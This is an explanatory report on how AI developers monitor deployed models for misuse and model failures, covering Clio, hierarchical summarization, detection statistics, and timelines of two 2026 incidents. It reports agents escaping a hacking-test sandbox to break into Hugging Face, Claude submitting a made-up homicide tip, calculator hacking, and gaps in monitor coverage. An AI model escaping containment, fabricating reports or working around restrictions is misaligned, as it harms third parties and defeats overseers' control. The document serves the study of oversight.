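In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another group, accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. A further pattern revealed accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

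These discoveries only partly support the hopeful view. Anthropic's rules already prohibited coordinated abuse, explicit content and reselling, so Clio revealed unexpected forms of known harms. Before the 2024 US elections, staff ran Clio on political conversations to look for unforeseen risks, but most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaigning work, which the rules also prohibited.

Clio also helped find weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. The team had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the team could look for classifier errors where they disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They wrongly flagged requests for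 help with job applications and descriptions of how well monsters fight in the game Dungeons & Dragons. The team could find these errors without suspecting them beforehand. But if Claude and the classifiers both miss a type of harm, a group of conversations containing it scores low on both measures and looks safe.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a harm is absent. They treat its results as leads for people to investigate and don't punish users on that evidence alone.

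### Privacy against detail

Conversations with a chatbot can include medical histories and company secrets, so Clio tells the models to omit private information when they describe a conversation and again when they summarise a group. It also drops groups that come from too few accounts, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the team found no private information in the final output.

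These protections also remove detail that an investigator might need. Anthropic therefore uses a less private version of Clio for safety investigations than for research. This version leaves out the minimum group size and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

Even the research version may leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations it targeted, using only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. The share fell when the targets were mixed into a larger set of conversations. Testers in an outside audit commissioned by Anthropic had been unable to identify any user, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit did not consider attackers who can both add conversations and read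 the results.

That combination became more plausible in spring 2026, when Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations, after Anthropic staff had read every group summary. The data left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the outside researchers could not find problems specific to those users.

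*Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the results. The guarantee doesn't depend on a language model following instructions to leave out private details. But limiting each record's influence also hides a harm that appears in only one record.

### Searching one user's history

Clio looks for patterns across many users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a complementary Anthropic method that examines a single user's activity, developed for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The request looks the same in both cases, but the user's history may differ.

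A language model summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the user's overall activity, citing examples that a person can check. Staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful.

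The instructions list known harms and tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which were not on the list. This is a useful advance on a classifier with fixed categories. But most people would recognise an attempt to buy bomb ingredients as dangerous, and so would a model trained on what people write. The method can make up for gaps in a list, but we have less reason to expect it to recognise a harm that nobody has described.

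Williams and colleagues use a related method in which they simulate a deployment and have an automated auditor search the new model's replies for types of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list. They report that this audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They ran this test in hindsight, which is easier because the researchers already know which finding counts as a success.

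### Linking accounts and cases

Some harms can't be seen in any single conversation. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 artificial personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and according to Anthropic, no exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it.

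Threat-intelligence teams deal with this by combining evidence from many sources. In one investigation, Anthropic found about 70 seemingly independent news sites that had published almost identical articles within three minutes. The sites shared hosting that investigators traced to a single Claude account. The French advertising agency behind the account was selling political influence to clients. In another case, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, so a monitor that judged each account separately would have had only a fraction of the evidence.

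This work often starts with a suspicion about a person, region or method, so investigators are more likely to find new activity related to cases they already know. It also takes skilled people a long time. But investigators can use evidence from outside the AI system, such as website registrations and social media posts, to find out what a user did with the AI's answers.

### Reports from outside

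Sometimes the first sign of a problem comes from someone without access to the system's records, as when nurses complained about the sepsis alerts in Michigan. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people reported 38.3% and automated monitors reported the rest.

Outside reports also help find deliberate misuse. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report were found through tips. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted the company to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI shared information about an operation in Kenya after noticing activity on its own platform. Anthropic chose the nine cases because they were notable, so the proportion may not hold for misuse in general. But its own monitoring had apparently not detected either operation before the tips,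 and it built new detectors from both.

Public databases collect such reports from across the industry. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public. Someone investigating a failure in one product can use these databases to look for similar failures in others.

News coverage is a poor sample of harm, however. Journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults a celebrity than about a benefits system that wrongly rejects one applicant in 200, and the rejected applicants may not know that an AI system was involved. A rise in reported incidents can reflect more harm or just more press interest. The databases also use different criteria for inclusion. The OECD counts only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database includes near misses. Other high-risk industries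 collect reports of near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for this. Records limited to actual harm do little to help operators find a danger before it hurts anyone.

### From a finding to a detector

A discovery protects people only if the operator acts on it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out the team's sequence as detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening safeguards and sharing findings. For most discoveries, whether of misuse or of a model's own failures, the work comes down to four steps:

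1. **Confirm it.** Investigators check the original records and rule out innocent explanations.
2. **Search past logs.** They look for earlier examples, which show how common the problem is and who else it affects.
3. **Write a test and a detector.** The test shows whether a new model or safeguard still has the problem, and the detector watches for it in live use.
4. **Check related systems.** The same weakness may exist in other models or at other companies.

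In one case Anthropic investigated, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions. Investigators had to piece those sessions together to confirm what the group was doing. One clue was that, within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group asked Claude why the test had failed.

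Anthropic then searched for connected accounts and banned every one it could link to the group. Alongside its work on this and five other weapons cases, it developed new tests of how well models can help build conventional weapons or locate people from small amounts of information. It also launched classifiers for requests about weapons development and powerful explosives, and shared what it had learned with government and industry partners. These steps did not undo the harm already done, because the simulation tools the group had built work without Claude. Anthropic gives no error rates for the new classifiers, so outsiders can't judge how many similar projects they would catch.

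An operator can search only as far back as its records go. In its work on biological misuse, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. An operator can't search conversations that it deleted under a zero-retention agreement, and some of the users in these biology cases had reached Claude through a zero-retention service.

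A good test recreates the situation in which the failure occurred. After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic added a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. A well-behaved model has to give up, while one with the old problem may go outside that scope.

A detector can be narrow or broad. After many investigations, Anthropic builds a narrow one from the behaviour of the group it investigated, which will cause few false alarms but mostly catches the same people when they return. A broader detector can catch others who do something similar, but it will also stop more legitimate users. To find common features, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year. It found that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that how they organise AI's work now matters more. It updated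 its classifiers and probes accordingly. Because the analysis covered only accounts Anthropic had already caught, the new detectors may still miss users whose methods differ from those of the banned users.

Once a problem has a name and a detector, developers can track it with the fixed methods described earlier, as OpenAI did when it measured calculator hacking again in GPT-5.4.

### Estimating what remains unseen

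Suppose a problem occurs in a share p of conversations and reviewers read n of them at random. The chance that at least one of those conversations contains the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How common the problem is | 5,000 read | 100,000 read | 1,000,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
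| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

People can do the reading for the first column, but the others require a machine to do most of it. The figures are the best case because they assume the reader recognises the problem on sight. If a reader recognises only one example in ten, p falls to a tenth of its value, and the 63% for 100,000 conversations drops to 9.5%.

Methods that look for patterns need more than one example. A problem that affects one conversation in 100,000 will appear about ten times in a million conversations. If reviewers must see ten cases before they notice a new type of misbehaviour, as Williams and colleagues assumed, they have about a 54% chance of noticing this one, compared with over 99.9% if one case were enough. A clustering tool that drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations will almost never give the problem its own group.

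The formula requires a value for p, which is unknown for a problem that nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate does not need p. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Reviewers sort the cases they have found by kind and count the kinds that appear exactly once. That count, divided by the total number of cases, estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. If 60 of 2,000 harmful conversations are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 3%.

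To see why this works, take one of the 2,000 cases out and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been new to the reviewers only if none of the other 1,999 cases was of the same kind. That is true of exactly the 60 cases whose kind appears once. More formally, if kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases, the average chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is the sum over all kinds of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

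The average share of cases that are the only one of their kind is the sum of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two expressions differ only by one in the exponent, which makes almost no difference when n is large.

The estimate helps an operator decide whether more reading is worthwhile. At 3%, reading another 1,000 harmful cases would take about 50 hours and should turn up about 30 cases of kinds not seen in the first 2,000. If another 30 kinds have appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9% to 4.1%. But the estimate doesn't measure how much harm the unseen kinds would do, which could range from new ways to send spam to a new way to make a weapon.

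The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample, are independent of each other, and come from the same mixture as future cases. If the 2,000 cases are ones that a classifier flagged, the estimate applies only to future flagged cases, not to those the classifier misses.

The result also depends on how finely reviewers sort cases. If they use ten broad categories, there may be none with just one case, and the estimate falls to zero. If they sort by exact method, hundreds of cases may be unique. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that an old scheme based on technology might now put most incidents under "other". A new kind of harm placed under "other" would not count as new.

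People who misuse a system on purpose violate the other assumptions. One group can produce thousands of nearly identical cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 cases came from a single operation. Counting that operation once leaves about 1,000 cases, 60 of them still unique, and the estimate doubles to 6%. Attackers also change their methods when someone blocks them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Other attackers try to stay out of the sample, so the estimate will usually be too low for deliberate misuse. It is better suited to a model's own mistakes in a stable product, as long as reviewers read a random sample.

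### Models that nobody can watch

All the search methods above need records, and for many systems the developer has none. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately. The developer doesn't see those conversations and can't ban users. If someone later discovers a new danger, the developer can't add a detector to the copies already in use.

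A case from Mali shows how little a developer can do about a system that runs on someone else's computers. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on the service's own machines with local models, so the ban did not affect it. Anthropic could see the engineering work only because the consultant had used Claude for it.

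Closer monitoring may also push some misuse out of sight. After Anthropic's classifier blocked requests about making a virus more dangerous, investigators found a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and the platform now sends biology requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. If those models run on another company's servers, that company can still look for the requests, which is a reason for developers to share what they find. Nobody can look for them if the models run on the operator's own computers.

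Some partial substitutes exist. Companies that host open models for customers can monitor their own services, and outside researchers can study published weights, which may reveal flaws in the model but not how people use it. Evidence about private copies comes mostly from victims, journalists and seized equipment, so the sceptics' view is strongest for those copies.

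## Whether warnings come early enough and lead to action

Even if a developer has all the records it needs, a warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The choice between fixed and adaptive rules, or between people and machines, may therefore matter less than whether the monitor covers the activity and whether anyone responds.

Suppose an operator's monitor covers half of what its AI agents do and catches 90% of the serious problems in that half, and staff act in time on half the alarms. The operator then stops 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 23%, of all serious problems. A better detector that catches 99% would raise this to only 25%, while extending the old detector to 90% of the activity would raise it to about 41%. Improving the detector would help more if the operator already had full coverage and reliable staff but a detector that missed most problems. Which improvement matters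 most depends on what usually goes wrong, and two incidents from July 2026 provide some evidence of that.

### The parts of a delay

To find out where an incident's delay arose, investigators can date six moments:

1. The problem starts.
2. A sign of it first appears in a record.
3. A monitor raises an alarm.
4. A person understands what is wrong.
5. Someone contains the problem.
6. The operator tells those affected and the public.

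The detection delay runs from the first moment to the fourth. Better detectors mainly shorten the gap between the first record and the alarm. The gap between alarm and recognition depends on how many alarms staff receive and how well they can interpret them. The gap before containment depends on who has the authority to stop the system.

How often a monitor runs also affects the delay. If a check runs every T days and has a chance q of catching an ongoing problem each time, the average wait for an alarm is

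T × (1/q − 1/2)

A weekly check with a 50% chance of catching a problem each time it runs takes 10.5 days on average to catch it, and a daily check with the same chance takes 1.5 days. But a check that never covers the relevant records will never catch the problem, however often it runs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find solutions to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the models ran without the safeguards used in its products so that the test would measure their full ability.

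OpenAI did have monitoring in place. Security software watched the research environment for suspicious network activity and unusual use of accounts. The company also had models that read its agents' written reasoning, but it had concentrated these on the coding agents its staff used, not on research tests. These were the main warnings:

| Date | Sign | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alarm |
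| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network | Security software, then on-call staff | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs of a serious internal compromise | Monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July |
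| 19 July | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Security software | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Some of OpenAI's staff had therefore known about part of the problem for about six weeks when the break-in began. The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in, and on-call staff worked out that the agents were using an internal service to pass messages. A faster detector would not have helped much, because the delay came after the alarm.

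OpenAI's monitoring never raised an alarm about the break-in itself. The alarm on 19 July came nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. It concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff discovered the connection to the break-in while investigating. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company found the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals. The combination of several signals revealed the compromise.

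OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. Containment took longer. The company had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

The type of monitoring still mattered. Network probing is weak evidence of trouble in a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to attack something. Their written reasoning was much clearer evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while considering the attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring this reasoning could have given the on-call staff stronger grounds to stop the test.

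OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. The warning would also have been much shorter than the two weeks the June alarm gave, and it would have helped only if staff had responded differently.

The case can't show how often OpenAI's product safeguards fail, because they were switched off. In early experiments after the incident, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each of the agent runs tested. The usual product instructions and software also cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its earlier level. The breakdown in communication is more relevant to public use, because what one team at a company notices about a product also has to reach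 someone who can stop the system, and stopping a product affects customers as well as researchers.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The second incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic sells to the public, but it happened during an automated test run by Anthropic, not while a customer was using the model. In the test, Claude made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July, Claude reached a real page about an unsolved murder and filled in the police department's tip form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

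Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". So the test had a gap in its rules as well as in its monitoring.

Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

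Here are the two timelines side by side:

| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Problem starts | 11 July | 18 July |
| First record | By 11 July | 18 July |
| Alarm | 19 July | None reported |
| Developer recognises it | 20 July | 28 September |
| Developer tells those affected | 20 July | 7 October |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 9 October |
| Detection delay | 9 days | 72 days |

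Anthropic had a record of the false tip from the first day, so better record-keeping would not have shortened the 72 days. It lacked a check that would have gone through the record and flagged a form sent to the police. The harm was small because the website treated the tip as spam. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time, or done greater harm, long before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

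A single case from an automated test can't show how often Claude does this for customers. A customer watching the screen might have noticed the form immediately, but many customers leave agents to work unattended. In those cases, the developer may have fewer records than it had here, especially if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. The incident shows that a released model can affect strangers during a test, so operators need to monitor tests that use the live internet about as closely as public use.

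Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip along with other cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins by Claude models earlier in the year. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Such strict containment would be hard to apply to a product that customers buy because it can use the internet.

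### Records that nobody checked

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's first search for the earlier break-ins missed one because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff noticed the omission while preparing records for METR and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

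The fourth incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's second search, about 3,400 times as large as the first, scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A more accurate detector would not have helped the first search, which did not cover the right files.

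A similar gap affected conversations between Claude and about 50,000 contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking the contractors' requests. It also stopped the system from recording which requests the filters had flagged or sending them to reviewers. This case is closer to public use than either July incident because the contractors were real people and most could hold open-ended conversations. The raw transcripts still existed, and Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review what the contractors had written. Until then, a more accurate classifier would not have helped, because reviewers could not see its flags.

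An operator can look for such gaps by regularly comparing the number of sessions its systems ran with the number its monitors processed. If a million sessions ran and the monitors processed 900,000, someone should find out what happened to the other 100,000. The comparison doesn't require judging which sessions are harmful.

### Targets and response plans

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends setting targets for mean time to detection (the average delay in detecting incidents), monitoring in proportion to risk, and running checks when particular events occur. In the Philadelphia test, a check triggered when Claude submitted a form to an outside website might have alerted someone to the tip within minutes. But the test's designers would have had to list form submissions as a trigger, and their instructions suggest that they hadn't thought of it.

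Mean time to detection is useful but easy to misread. Suppose a company finds nine incidents in a year, each one day after it began, for an average of one day. It then searches its old logs and finds a tenth incident that began 200 days earlier. The average rises to about 21 days, although the company now knows more about its incidents. A manager with a target for this average would have a reason not to search. The average also leaves out incidents that nobody discovers, so the published figure will usually be too low.

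The average also depends on which dates the company chooses. In the Hugging Face case, the delay is nine days if counted from the break-in and 69 days if counted from the agents' first unauthorised message on 12 May. If the internal team's observation in late May counts as discovery, OpenAI detected the problem before the break-in. Operators should therefore publish the dates behind the average and report separately how long they took to contain each incident.

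A response plan specifies in advance who can stop the system and when they must do so. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams urged developers of the most capable models to prepare such plans, with options ranging from restricting some users to withdrawing a model entirely.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a more specific rule, under which it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alarms page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

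When staff were unsure in June, they advised letting the test continue. The new rule would have required them to stop it unless they could show that the alarm was false. This change makes sense when a pause is cheap. If pausing a test costs $20,000 in idle computers and a break-in would cost $20 million, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.1%. If the system were a public product and a pause cost $2 million, the chance would have to be above 10%. Operators of public products therefore need ways to stop one account, tool or type of action without stopping everything.

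Anthropic has automated the first step for its tests with a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the problems it recognises, this cuts the time between alarm and containment to almost nothing. The classifier would do nothing about a false tip in a test where Claude was supposed to have internet access.

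### Reporting deadlines in law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. In practice, this duty will begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the same postponed dates as the monitoring duty in Article 72.

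The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they don't directly shorten the detection delay. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline. But Claude had submitted the tip 72 days before Anthropic found it, so the police didn't hear about it until 81 days after it was submitted.

The Act's definition of a serious incident also covers only harm that has occurred. The false tip probably would not have qualified, because it never reached an investigator. OpenAI's warnings before 11 July might not have qualified either, although they were the ones that gave the company time to act.

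California's SB 53 is somewhat broader. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception during tests designed to elicit it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

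### Cost, responsibility and incentives

Better coverage costs money and produces more alarms for people to check. OpenAI wants its reasoning monitors to cover every workload in which a model can use tools, and says it is investing significantly more computing power to do so. An operator can save money by monitoring low-risk uses less closely, but it may misjudge the risk. The Philadelphia test, for example, probably looked like one of the safer things an AI company could do.

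Responsibility is often unclear, both within and between companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the signs of an incident may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider and the firms that build products on the model, so no single organisation can see them all. In July, Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in but didn't know that OpenAI's agents had caused it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they had broken in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. The companies made the connection three days later, when they found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. A shared contact point for AI incidents might have saved some of that time, but only if OpenAI had known to report its earlier warnings there.

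Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. When Anthropic told the police about a tip the police had never noticed, they publicly criticised Anthropic. A company that had not searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose. Some silence is legitimate, as when Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But outsiders cannot tell this from silence that protects a company's reputation.

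The two July cases are mildly encouraging, because both developers published embarrassing details within two weeks of recognising the problem. But they are a biased sample, because it can't include incidents that companies kept secret. OpenAI also had less choice about disclosing than Anthropic, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating who was responsible.

Legal duties to report can improve these incentives. If every developer has to report, an honest one no longer looks worse than its silent competitors. A duty to report near misses would have covered more of the warnings in these cases than a duty limited to actual harm. It would also produce many more reports, so regulators would need staff to read them. A company could still avoid reporting by not looking for problems.

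Outside assessment helps with that last problem. Anthropic discovered its gap in coverage because it had to assemble records for METR, before METR had analysed them. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study its agents' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But these investigations depended on the developers' records and cooperation, and came after the harm.

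An assessor could also test the response beforehand by staging a harmless incident without telling the on-call staff. The assessor would know exactly when the problem began and could time every step until someone stops the system. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research environment to test whether its controls work. A drill that included the on-call staff would also show whether they stop a test when the evidence is as unclear as it was on 27 June.
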